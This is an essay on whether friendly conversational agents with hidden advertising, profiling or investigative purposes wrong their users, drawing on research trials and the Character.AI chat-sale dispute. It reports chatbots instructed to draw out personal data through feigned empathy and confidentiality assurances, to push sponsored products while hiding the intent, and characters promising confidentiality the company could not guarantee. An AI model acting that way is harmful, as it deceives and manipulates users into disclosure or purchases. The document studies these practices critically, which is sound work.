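# Whether friendly conversational agents with hidden commercial or investigative purposes wrong their users

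## Friendly conversational agents with undisclosed purposes

A companion agent is a conversational program that presents itself as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies sell such programs openly to people who want someone to talk to. Others sell a general assistant that comes to fill the same role. If it remembers a user's divorce and asks how she slept, it is a confidant to her, whatever its maker calls it. Either kind of agent may also serve a purpose its users don't know about, such as building an advertising profile or gathering evidence for an investigation. The moral question is whether the people who run such an agent wrong its users and, if so, how.

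The philosophical survey *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships* reserves the term "Social AI" for agents that companies develop and market mainly to meet social needs. Replika, an American app, had more than 10 million users by 2023, and Xiaoice, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014, had reportedly talked with over 660 million people. These counts combine people who confide in a program every night with those who tried it once. They also leave out people who treat ordinary chatbots as companions and therapists, which AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes as increasingly common. A definition based on marketing would therefore leave out much of what matters. The survey's test for a relationship is independent of marketing and depends on whether the exchanges persist over many meetings, change in character over time, fit the individual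 user, and lead that user to attribute attitudes, emotions or goals to the system, if only playfully.

The deployer is the company, agency or researcher that runs the agent and sets its purposes, and may not be the firm that wrote the software. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) proposes thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives come from the deploying organisation, except that a program, unlike a human seller, has no moral accountability. If that is right, any duty to the user has to fall on the deployer. The paper adds that the deployer's objectives rarely match users' well-being. That claim is open to doubt, since a company that depends on subscriptions has some reason to want contented subscribers, but the point about accountability does not depend on it.

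A purpose is covert when the deployer gives it to the agent, it shapes the conversation, and nobody has effectively told the user about it. A model that flatters people as an accident of its training has a fault, but not a covert purpose, because no deployer gave it that aim. A company that stores conversations only to repair faults, and never lets the stored text influence what the agent asks, may owe its users an explanation, but its purpose is not covert because it does not shape the conversation. A user has been effectively told only if she had a realistic chance to notice and understand the disclosure before she spoke, so a sentence deep in a document that hardly anyone opens is not enough. Such a sentence might still change what the deployer may do, but that is a question about consent, which this definition does not settle.

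### That it is a machine, and what the machine is for

A deployer can conceal that an agent is a machine without concealing its purpose, and vice versa. A customer on a shop's chat line may know that the aim is to sell her a mattress but wrongly believe that a clerk is typing. A companion's user more often knows that it is a machine but not what it is for. *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships* quotes a Replika user who said of the companion "I knew he was an AI" and, a moment later, "He is real to me." Knowing this would not have revealed to the user what the company did with the conversations. A label with the words "you are chatting with an AI" therefore does not disclose the agent's purpose.

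Users can also know that a company is behind an agent without keeping it in mind. AIhub observes that people who treat chatbots as companions easily forget that companies ultimately create them for profit and so have a motive to profile users thoroughly. Someone may acknowledge the company's role to a friend, then talk to the agent that evening as though no company were involved.

In *Peeping HALs*, an essay on artificial intelligence and privacy, the legal scholar Calo (2010) reviews experiments in which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass took known findings about how people treat one another and replaced one of the people with a computer. Subjects responded to a computer's flattery, criticism and politeness much as they would to a person's, even when they were familiar with technology. Calo also cites the Stanford researcher B.J. Fogg's point that computers have a reputation for being credible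 and unbiased, which a deployer can exploit to hide an intent to persuade. If Fogg is right, telling users that they are talking to a machine might even make them less likely to suspect its purpose, since someone who would wonder what a new human friend was after may not think to wonder about software.

### The buddy bots

The worry is older than today's language models. In 2001 a New York startup, ActiveBuddy, released SmarterChild, a program that people could chat with on AOL Instant Messenger, then a popular messaging service. According to *SmarterChild* (Hsu, 2025), a short history for the Computer History Museum, human writers composed every reply. Pattern-matching rules searched the user's message for key words, stored details such as the user's name, and selected a script. Users added the program to their "Buddy List". ActiveBuddy had meant it to deliver stock quotes, sports scores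 and weather, but soon found that 97% of users, many of them teenagers, were just chatting. The company had trouble making money from this, and one thing it tried was building bots for brands.

One such agent was ELLEgirlBuddy, which went online on 19 February 2002 to promote the website and magazine *ELLEgirl*. ActiveBuddy supplied the technology, but the publisher, Lagardère, was the deployer because it decided what the bot was for. The bot claimed to be sixteen. It described a family and a life in San Francisco, typed lines such as "y did u say that?", and sometimes wrote about problems with its body image. The trade report *IM Marketing Picks up Steam* (2002) quotes Judy Koutsky, a senior director at the publisher, as saying that teenagers who went online to talk to the bot "are also talking to a friend". Koutsky credited it with more visitors and subscriptions, and said that over half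 of the girls who tried it came back. These claims came from a satisfied client a month after launch, with nothing to compare them to. They are weak evidence that the bot worked, but better evidence of what the publisher wanted from it.

ELLEgirlBuddy's promotional purpose was hardly covert, since the bot carried the magazine's name and recommended the magazine. The recording was less open. Calo reports that the bot's operators kept every reply from millions of conversations and used the record to make later conversations more familiar, which deepened the trust that led users to reply. The same record could also have been used to target advertisements, but that possibility does not establish that anyone did so.

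In 2004, the Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr published "Bots, Babes and the Californication of Commerce". According to his summary in *Journal Articles*, a page about his own work, he argued that businesses could use artificial intelligence to simulate familiarity and create an illusion of friendship, sometimes to misdirect consumers, while secretly watching them. He argued that this weakened people's ability to make informed choices, and with it the principle of consent on which data protection law relies. Kerr asked what would happen if someone programmed bots to befriend children and influence lonely old people on a mass scale, and remarked that the technology of 2004 could already do most of it.

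A year later Kerr and Marcus Bornfreund stated the worry most sharply in an article on what they named "BuddyBots". They discussed affective computing, which uses cognitive science and artificial intelligence to build characters that win a consumer's trust. They argued that businesses could exploit this trust for "clandestine consumer profiling under the guise of friendly conversation", and had already used such programs to collect personal information and private communications without lawful consent. Steeves and Kerr (2005), in *Virtual Playgrounds and Buddybots*, applied the argument to children between nine and fourteen. A bot that logs its conversations with a child puts a "virtual person" between the child and the brand, and can suggest what clothes to wear and what films to see.

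Kerr and his co-authors object to a false appearance of friendship, secret recording, defective consent and the abuse of trust. ELLEgirlBuddy seemed to involve all four, but they can occur separately. A deployer might secretly record conversations with a bot that doesn't pretend to be a friend, or simulate friendship and record nothing.

### Erickson's fake friend dilemma

The programs of 2002 chose among prewritten scripts, whereas current models compose a new reply to whatever the user confides, and far more people rely on them for advice. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) introduced the "fake friend dilemma", in which a user thinks that an agent is acting in her best interest when it has other goals. The paper concerns people who ask a chatbot questions they might once have typed into a search engine. Its examples follow an imaginary user with symptoms of depression who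 asks ChatGPT how to feel better. One reply gives sensible advice but includes a "refreshing Pepsi". Another recommends Lexapro, an antidepressant, in what reads like medical guidance but could be a paid placement, and the last suggests vodka for a quick lift.

Erickson wrote prompts to elicit these replies and did not claim that ChatGPT was producing anything similar on its own. The examples show that a model can work a sponsor's message into sympathetic advice, but not that any deployer does this. ChatGPT carried no paid advertising when the paper appeared. That soon began to change, and *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* cites announcements about bringing advertising to ChatGPT.

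Erickson (2026), in *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, widened the idea from search to conversational AI in general. The paper defines the dilemma as a condition in which users trust agents that appear supportive while pursuing goals out of line with the users' own. Its typology of harms includes covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioral nudging (steering people's choices with small prompts) and surveillance. Unlike advertising, propaganda and nudging, which add something to the conversation, surveillance takes information from it, and can do so even when all the advice the user receives is sound.

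"Dilemma" is a loose name for this, since the user sees no choice to make. More importantly, Erickson's condition differs somewhat from a covert purpose. It depends on whether the agent's goals fit the user's, whereas a purpose is covert when the user does not know about it. A clinic might run a friendly agent that secretly watches former patients for signs of relapse, entirely for their benefit. Its purpose would be covert but compatible with the patients' own aims. A shop, on the other hand, may announce that its cheerful assistant works on commission. Some customers will still trust it too much, and they will have the problem Erickson describes even though nobody hid anything.

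### Wronging and harming

Erickson's typology classifies harms. Harming someone means making them worse off, while wronging someone means breaching a duty owed to them. Suppose a stranger picks the lock of a woman's house while she is at work, sits inside for an hour, and leaves without taking, breaking or reading anything. She never finds out. It is hard to say how the visit left her worse off, yet the stranger has wronged her, because it was for her to decide who comes in. People can also be harmed without being wronged. If a better baker opens across the street from an old one and draws away half the customers, the old baker is worse off, but the newcomer has not wronged him.

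Some will argue that the trespass did harm the owner because it set back her interest in controlling her home. But this counts every breach of a right as a harm, so harm can no longer explain why the breach was wrong. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could reply instead that break-ins usually cause fear and loss, so a rule against them is worth having even though this one caused neither. That is a good reason to forbid the act, but it less clearly explains why the stranger owes an apology to this woman rather than to the public at large.

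The distinction affects what counts as evidence about companion agents. If researchers found that lonely people felt better after a month with an agent, that would be evidence about harm, but it would not show whether the deployer had respected its users. A deployer can also break a rule without wronging its users. For example, if a company files its accounts late, the people who chat with its product have no special grievance.

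### Mara and Sam

This section uses four invented cases to test one suspected wrong at a time. In each, a woman named Mara talks every night to an agent named Sam. Sam asks about her day, stores her answers and writes as a friend would. (Verbs like "asks" describe Sam's output and don't imply that it has a mind.) Mara knows that Sam is a program. The cases differ in the deployer's purpose and in what she knows about it. They don't specify whether she ends up worse off.

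In Case A, the hidden sale, a company instructs Sam to learn about Mara's income, health and relationships and sells the answers, all without telling her. ELLEgirlBuddy would have come close to this case if its publisher had sold the logs.

In case B, the buried notice, the company gives Sam the same instruction and makes the same sale, but it states both in a policy that Mara accepted without reading. SGT Star, a virtual recruiter on the US Army's website, is a partial precedent. Calo notes that the Army disclosed in its privacy policy that it recorded everything anyone typed to the program, but people notoriously don't read such policies. SGT Star was somewhat more open than Sam, because it told visitors who asked about privacy that it kept a record of its chats. It also played a sergeant, which puts visitors on notice in a way that playing a friend does not.

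In case C, the open trade, Sam explains before each question of this sort what the company will use the answer for. Mara can refuse without penalty, and Sam goes on talking to her as before. The company still makes money from Sam's friendly manner, so anyone who objects to C must object to something other than secrecy. C differs from B in both the timely explanation and the freedom to refuse without penalty, so anyone who argues from the contrast has to say which difference matters.

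In case D ("the investigator"), a police force deploys Sam to learn whether Mara belongs to a criminal group. It hides this purpose from her because a warning would defeat the inquiry. The purpose is not commercial, and most of the public, perhaps including Mara in other circumstances, would want the police to pursue it. The case leaves open whether she belongs to such a group, since the police do not know either when they begin.

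## How friendly conversation yields personal data and what companies do with it

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the researchers instructed a chatbot to collect personal facts. When one user asked for advice on planning a honeymoon, the chatbot asked how the couple had met and whether the wedding was soon. The user's answer included much that wasn't needed for travel advice: the couple had met at sixteen, they would marry in August, and the user's mother had opposed the marriage and still did.

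A deployer that wants to use such an answer has to store it, work out what it implies, and combine it with earlier answers in a profile. It can then choose advertisements based on the profile, train a model on the text, or sell the record. Case A covers the whole process, from Sam's question to the sale. Real deployers may stop at any step, and they vary widely in what they tell users about each one.

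### A trial of four ways of asking

Zhan and colleagues built twelve chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three openly available language models, two small (Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) and one larger (Llama 3 70B). They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each person to one chatbot. The researchers excluded 98 of the 600 who finished because they had failed an attention check, hardly used the chatbot, or ticked the same answer to every question. This left 502 participants, with 40 to 45 for each chatbot. Participants could talk about anything they liked. The researchers first told them only that the study concerned their experience of the chatbot, then explained its real purpose at the end, when anyone could withdraw.

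The benign chatbots had an ordinary instruction to converse that didn't mention personal information. The direct ones openly asked for it at every turn. The user-benefit chatbots first did what the user wanted, such as suggesting books, and then asked, on the theory that people will trade privacy for something useful. The reciprocal chatbots also helped before asking, but they acted like friends as well, offering sympathy and emotional support, telling short stories about other people's experiences, passing no judgment and assuring users of confidentiality. This reciprocity strategy uses empathy, reassurance and apparent confidences to draw out self-disclosure (the telling of personal facts about oneself) in return.

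A program then counted the personal facts in each conversation, looking for 103 kinds. One researcher checked 60 conversations by hand and found high agreement with the program's results. Participants told the benign chatbots almost nothing. They told the direct and user-benefit chatbots the most. These two collected similar amounts, although the researchers had predicted that the user-benefit style would collect more than any other. The reciprocal chatbots collected significantly more than the benign ones and significantly less than the other two. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, while health and income were less common.

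The paper plots these amounts but doesn't give averages. King's College London said in its press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), that malicious chatbots could lead users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The benign chatbots collected close to nothing, so almost any amount looks large when divided by theirs, and the ranking is more reliable than the multiple.

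For two of the groups that used the largest model, the researchers also counted how many people disclosed anything. In the user-benefit group 39 of 40 did (97.5%), and in the reciprocal group 40 of 43 did (93%). By comparison, only 12 of 50 other people (24%) filled in any part of a web form that offered a more personal chat in return for their details. The comparison is rough because the researchers recruited the form group separately instead of randomly assigning people to a form or a chatbot. The form also had a button for continuing without giving any details, whereas a person in conversation has to ignore a question or refuse to answer it.

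After chatting, participants rated their chatbot on five-point scales. They judged the direct and user-benefit chatbots significantly riskier for their privacy than the reciprocal or benign ones, and found the questions these chatbots asked more excessive and less relevant. They trusted the direct chatbots less than both the reciprocal and the benign ones. The researchers found no significant difference between the reciprocal and benign chatbots in trust, or in whether the questions seemed relevant and justified. One participant said using a reciprocal chatbot was like "chatting with a friend on a messaging app", while another wrote of a direct one, "I felt like I was being interrogated."

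Participants also reported giving false or incomplete information to the direct and user-benefit chatbots more often than to the others. The researchers could check some of these reports because Prolific already held a few facts about each person, such as age, gender, country of residence and employment status. Among 40 people whose false answers they confirmed, 33 had used a direct or user-benefit chatbot and only four a reciprocal one. Reciprocity obtained less information than blunt questions did, although both the paper and the press release call it the most effective strategy. More of what it obtained was true, however, and people minded less.

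The difference in how much risk people felt matters more for ethics than the totals do. All three data-seeking styles had the same aim and fed the same kind of record, so an answer would be used the same way whichever style drew it out. People who felt pressed by a direct chatbot could protect themselves, and many did, by giving an invented name, an age range, or "a small city" instead of the city's name. The reciprocal chatbots posed the same danger but removed the unease that would have prompted such precautions. Unease is an imperfect protection, but it may be the only one people have when nobody has told them what the questions are for.

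A more charitable reading of the result is that people may reasonably mind questions less when they keep to the subject and follow from what the person has just said, as the reciprocal chatbots' questions did. Patients likewise mind a doctor's questions less than a stranger's, but they know why the doctor is asking. The trial also can't show which feature put people at ease, because the researchers gave the reciprocal chatbots all of them at once. If it was mainly the assurance of confidentiality, the complaint against a deployer that meant to sell the answers would be that it lied. The complaint is harder to state if people were responding mainly to the sympathy, because a warm tone contains no claim that could be checked. A few participants disliked the warmth itself. They called the borrowed stories inauthentic, and one told the chatbot that it had no need of the information because "You're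 just an AI".

The trial has other limits. Its models are well behind those that people use now. The larger one collected significantly more personal data than the smaller two, so today's models might collect even more, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Each participant earned $4 for about twenty minutes and had only one conversation. Over several months, they might have come to trust a companion chatbot more, or learned to doubt it. They may also have been less guarded because a university ran the study. But many lied to the chatbots about facts that Prolific had already recorded and the researchers could look up, which suggests that they took the questions as seriously as they would have elsewhere.

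Two later studies had similar findings, though neither repeated the trial. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a related experiment with 84 participants, found that covertly data-seeking chatbots obtained more private information while users rated them as more empathetic and trustworthy. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a qualitative study, almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, sometimes about grief and trauma, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. A few stuck to typing because they found it too easy to get absorbed and say too much when speaking aloud. People often misjudge why they talked, so these accounts support the trial's result but could not have established it alone.

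### From stored answers to a profile

A companion agent has to store what its users tell it, or it could not ask on Tuesday about Monday's quarrel. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that conversations on Character.AI, an American service where people talk with invented characters, run for weeks or months, and that the company stores every exchange on its servers. A company can use the same records to build a profile of a user. An agent with no covert purpose would remember just as much, so users can learn little about an agent's purpose from how well it remembers them.

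Stored conversations can also reveal facts that the user never stated. If Mara mentions on Monday that she is working nights again, on Thursday that the ward was short of staff, and on Sunday that her landlord has written, a program can guess her occupation, her hours and roughly her income. She might have declined to give any of these if asked directly. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes how such cues build up over a conversation until a model can infer facts that the user never meant to reveal and could hardly have foreseen revealing. Zhan and colleagues withheld their participants' conversations from publication for the same reason. They could remove an address, but a series of jobs and dates may still identify someone who has given no name.

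For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that sorted each request into one of 576 topics and used a language model to write a profile of the user's demographics, interests and personality. The profile grew as the user kept typing, and was based on no more than 30 minutes of use. Nothing in such a profile distinguishes wrong guesses from right ones, and users who never see it can't correct the errors.

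Inference is a problem in case C, where Sam explains the purpose of each question. Mara can decline to state her income, but she can keep the company from inferring it only by saying less about everything, which would defeat the point of talking to Sam. Each explanation covers only the answer to that question, so for the trade to be as open as it looks, the company would also have to tell her what it infers from the rest of what she says. Mara also can't consent for the other people she mentions. The honeymooner's mother never used the chatbot, yet a fact about her family life went into the record.

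Companies also train models on conversations. Most participants in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) were unaware that their data could be used this way or that they could opt out. The risk is that a model memorises text it was trained on. Zhan and colleagues cite research on earlier models, including GPT-2 and Llama, in which 16.9% of the generated text contained memorised personal information. Whatever users may be owed here, training is not usually a covert purpose in the sense used so far, because it doesn't change what the agent asks. It would become one if a company secretly had the agent steer users toward subjects on which the company wanted more text.

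### Advertisements inside the answer

Users cannot object to a hidden purpose during a conversation unless they notice it, so it matters how often they do. The best evidence concerns advertising. Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot to use for writing, planning and anything else they liked. Some used an ordinary version, while others used one that included personalised product recommendations in its answers, either without a label or with a small "Sponsored" link. Between two thirds and seven eighths of those who got advertisements noticed that the chatbot had mentioned products or brands, but fewer recognised this as advertising. One said that it "felt like it was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the label did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked on it.

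Participants rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the answers without any. When they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive. The experiment placed a product in every answer where one was even remotely relevant, probably more often than a real company would, and less frequent advertising might be harder to notice. Several people who became suspicious asked the chatbot why it was recommending the products, or told it to stop, but did not open the notice.

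*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger test with more recent models. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a title from a catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without telling the readers, the researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no steering scored zero.

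| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books ranked first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

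A chat window alone had little effect on readers' choices. Readers chose sponsored books much more often when the researchers told the model to sell them. Even then, only 22.3% of readers noticed any steering, although those who did could usually say which book the chatbot had been promoting. When told to hide its intent, the chatbot persuaded fewer people, and only 14.6% noticed. The models almost always praised sponsored books, but praise was not the best predictor of a reader's choice. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had hedged about the others or described them flatly. However, the models chose these tactics case by case, so the pattern doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

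The labels lowered the share of readers who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, a difference that chance could explain. The low detection score under the labels, 35.1%, does not measure how many readers saw them, because the researchers asked whether people had perceived bias or promotional steering. A reader who had seen the word "Sponsored" might well have answered no, thinking that open labelling was not bias.

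Readers could also swap their book for a dollar. Those persuaded by a chatbot kept their books about as often as the rest, so there is little sign that the persuasion left them with something they valued less. When the researchers then revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group. A few people, then, preferred the dollar to the same book once they knew how they had come to choose it. That is the sort of evidence one would expect if covert selling could wrong people without making them worse off, but most readers who had kept their book still kept it after learning of the sponsorship.

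These experiments involved shopping and everyday tasks, not friendships. They also tested whether people can spot an advertisement, which involves a visible product. When a deployer only gathers information, users see only questions, and participants who talked to reciprocal chatbots in the trial by Zhan and colleagues found the questions relevant. People would probably detect covert profiling less often than covert selling, though none of these studies compared the two.

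### What companies have told users about advertising

Tang and colleagues report that by 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using people's chat histories to personalise advertisements. Salvi and colleagues note that major companies have since experimented with sponsored content in AI conversations, after chat advertising had earlier been described as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

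On 1 October 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would sell targeted advertising based on users' chats with its AI assistant. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of what AI chatbots expose about their users, cites a TechCrunch report on the plan from the same day. Meta said that the change would take effect on 16 December and that it would notify users beforehand in its apps and by email. It gave the example of a person who chats about hiking and later sees advertisements for boots. It said that it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects to choose advertisements, but it gave users no way to opt out while still using the assistant.

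A notice sent weeks before the change informs people better than a line in a policy, but it reaches them when they are not talking to the assistant. Someone who dismissed it in October probably will not have it in mind when she confides in the assistant in March. Still, the announcement did not describe a covert purpose. Meta proposed to use what people happened to say, and its plan did not require the assistant to ask any extra questions. Excluding sensitive subjects also offers some protection, but the exclusion depends on a conversation's topic, and a conversation about sleep or money can imply a good deal about health.

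OpenAI made a different kind of promise when it announced advertising tests in ChatGPT in January 2026. It said it would label advertisements and keep them separate from answers, that advertisers would not influence what ChatGPT wrote, and that it would not sell them users' conversations. The promise to keep advertisers from influencing answers is the important one. In the book experiment, sponsored titles attracted few extra readers when the chatbot merely showed them first, in neutral words, but many when it was instructed to sell them, with or without a label. Users can see whether an advertisement is labelled but not what instructions a model has, and Salvi and colleagues point out that auditors cannot easily check for hidden promotion without access to a system's aims and logs.

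### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

Companies can use conversations for advertising without selling the text, but in autumn 2026 the text of users' chats came up for sale. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October and planned to sell its assets. According to a court filing by the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, the service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

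Users had heard inconsistent things about who might read their conversations. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) quotes a press release in which California's attorney general said the company's privacy policy contained the words "we do not sell". The US Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" and found signs in it that the company could sell at least some users' chat histories. The company argued in court that the policy permitted a transfer.

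The characters gave simpler answers. The filing quotes one that told a user who had asked about privacy that it was "a safe, confidential space to share openly". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Language models learn from human writing, in which therapists do say such things, and the quotations do not show that the company asked for them. Still, the users who asked were sensible to question the party they were talking to, as people did with the chatbot in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. Only the company could have made the promises of confidentiality true or stopped its characters from making them.

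The states' objections are allegations, and some concern terms that may since have changed. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the planned auction. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports their claim that the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. They also said that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policies or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data. Earlier that month, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) had reported that the company's draft contract included none of the nine conditions the states had proposed.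 The bidder at that stage was a company formed one day before its bid, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect consumers. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports a statement from North Carolina's attorney general that by the end of November the court had ordered one.

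The company announced the outcome of the auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The same bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the platform, the brand and the AI models for over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyer belongs to a venture fund, Octave Fund I. In its announcement, the company denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, but that no accounts of anyone under 18 would move. The sale still needs the court's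 approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

Both descriptions of the deal could be accurate. Many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for a year, and a new owner needs the conversations to preserve the character's memory. But that owner will also have paid for a business that includes those conversations, which someone who had read "we do not sell" probably would not have expected. The price covers the brand, the models and the records together, so nobody can tell from it how much the conversations were worth to the buyer.

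The dispute may involve a different kind of wrong from case A, where Sam asks about Mara's income because the company means to sell the answer. Character.AI may not have planned to sell what users told its characters, or expected to go bankrupt. If so, it had no covert purpose to reveal during the conversations, and the users' grievance is that it let its characters promise confidentiality without binding itself or any later owner to keep that promise.

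## Whether hiding the purpose is deception

In case A, Sam can hide its purpose without saying anything false. It asks Mara what she earns, remembers that her sister is ill, and writes that her week sounds exhausting. A question is neither true nor false, and the remark about her week may be accurate. Character.AI's characters, by contrast, made promises that someone could compare with the company's conduct. Sam's hidden purpose is therefore deceptive only if people can be deceived without being told anything untrue.

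Hiding the purpose is deception on the traditional philosophical view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives that view as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving someone, unlike lying, does not require a statement. Kant's example was someone who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. An unmarried person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring, and people can also deceive by asking a question. Philosophers call it paltering when a speaker misleads with a deliberately chosen true statement. The encyclopedia's example is Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which he put in the present tense so that people would believe there had never been one.

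Deceiving someone also requires causing a false belief, so if Mara forms none, the company has at most tried to deceive her. She is likely to believe, falsely, that Sam asks about her income because of what she has just been saying, or so that it can be better company.

### A speaker that may have no beliefs

The intention to deceive is harder to identify than the false belief. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, a paper on robots that display feelings, argues that intention requires consciousness, so robots as we know them cannot intend to deceive. If so, the traditional definition of deception never applies to Sam itself, however misleading its conversation is.

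The philosopher Thomas Carson loosened the definition so that the deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as he does not believe it is true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. A program without beliefs meets this condition, as does a road sign. But Carson still requires that someone cause the belief intentionally, so the difficulty about Sam remains.

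In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac define deception by how a speaker ranks its goals. Speakers are ordinarily expected to follow certain norms. The best-known, described by the philosopher Paul Grice, are roughly to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. People also expect politeness and support, and these norms can conflict. On Bridewell and Isaac's account, a speaker deceives when an ulterior motive outranks the norms. A used-car salesman who says "These wheels are in great condition" may be lying, may not know whether it's true, or may be truthfully praising the wheels to distract the buyer from the car's other problems. In all three cases he puts selling the car above the norms. The ulterior motive can be to make the listener believe something false, but it doesn't have to be.

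In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher repeats a contrasting example from his earlier work. Someone asks a friend's opinion of a poem and hears "you must have put a lot of work into it". The answer is evasive, but it stays within what friends expect of each other. Danaher also thinks it is fine to say that a machine has goals, since even a simple algorithm has an output it aims to produce. An agent could therefore have an ulterior goal without having a mind.

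In case A the ulterior end is the sale. When a friend asks someone what she earns, she expects the reason to have something to do with her. But a good companion would ask some of Sam's questions anyway. If Mara says she may lose her job, a friend would naturally ask whether she has savings. On Bridewell and Isaac's account, that question is deceptive only if the aim of making a sale helped to prompt it, and even the company may not be able to tell whether it did for a single question. The company could find out over a month by running Sam with and without the instruction and comparing the questions Sam asked. Some difference should appear, since a covert purpose by definition shapes the conversation.

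A deployer might reply that the norms for talking to a companion app are still unsettled, because people have had only a few years to work them out, far less time than they have had with the norms of friendship. But a company that gives Sam a friend's manner has chosen to have Mara apply the norms of friendship, and it benefits when she does. Without that manner, she might be as guarded as people were with the direct chatbots in the trial by Zhan and colleagues.

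### What a machine can be deceptive about

Danaher thinks that an account limited to speech leaves out too much, because a robot can also mislead people by its looks and movements. On his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals, and this serves an ulterior end of the robot's or of a third party's. He distinguishes three forms by what the signal is about:

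- External state deception concerns the world outside the machine. A diagnostic robot might mislead a patient about her health to tempt her into treatment she doesn't need.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the machine has a capacity or inner state that it lacks.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that the machine has.

Critics of companion agents often object that the agents feign feelings. A program that writes "I missed you", they say, has missed nobody. Danaher argues that this is usually not deception, because people also judge one another's feelings by behaviour. His partner can't inspect his longing for her, so she has to go by what he says and does. He doesn't think other evidence should overrule behaviour. In his view, insisting that only a biological creature can have real feelings shows nothing more than a loyalty to biology. He also rejects the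 requirement of a brain, since some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else, and nobody would dismiss their affections after seeing a scan. He concludes that if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares for someone, that person is warranted in treating the care as genuine. The behaviour has to be rich as well as consistent, so painting eyes on a robot does not show that it can see. He calls this view ethical behaviourism and presents it as a claim about evidence, leaving open what feelings are.

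The comparison with hydrocephalus is less helpful for language models. Someone with that condition learned to express affection in the same way as other people, so it is natural to suppose that they have similar feelings. A model may write "I missed you" because its makers trained it on the writing of people who missed each other, which explains the sentence even if the model misses no one. Behaviour may therefore be poor evidence of a model's feelings, even if it is the best available. But Mara knows that Sam is a program and can make up her own mind about its affection, whereas she has no chance to do the same about the sale.

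Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, objects that the second and third forms can't be separated. A robot that fakes empathy conceals its lack of empathy, and one that holds its chin as if puzzled conceals that it could have answered at once. He counts both as deception. He has a point about the labels, but it still matters what the robot conceals. Unlike a robot that merely lacks empathy, one with a hidden camera is doing something to the user without her knowledge, and she would act differently if she knew. In a companion agent, the apparent affection may also stop the user from wondering about the agent's purpose.

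### The averted eyes and the charge of betrayal

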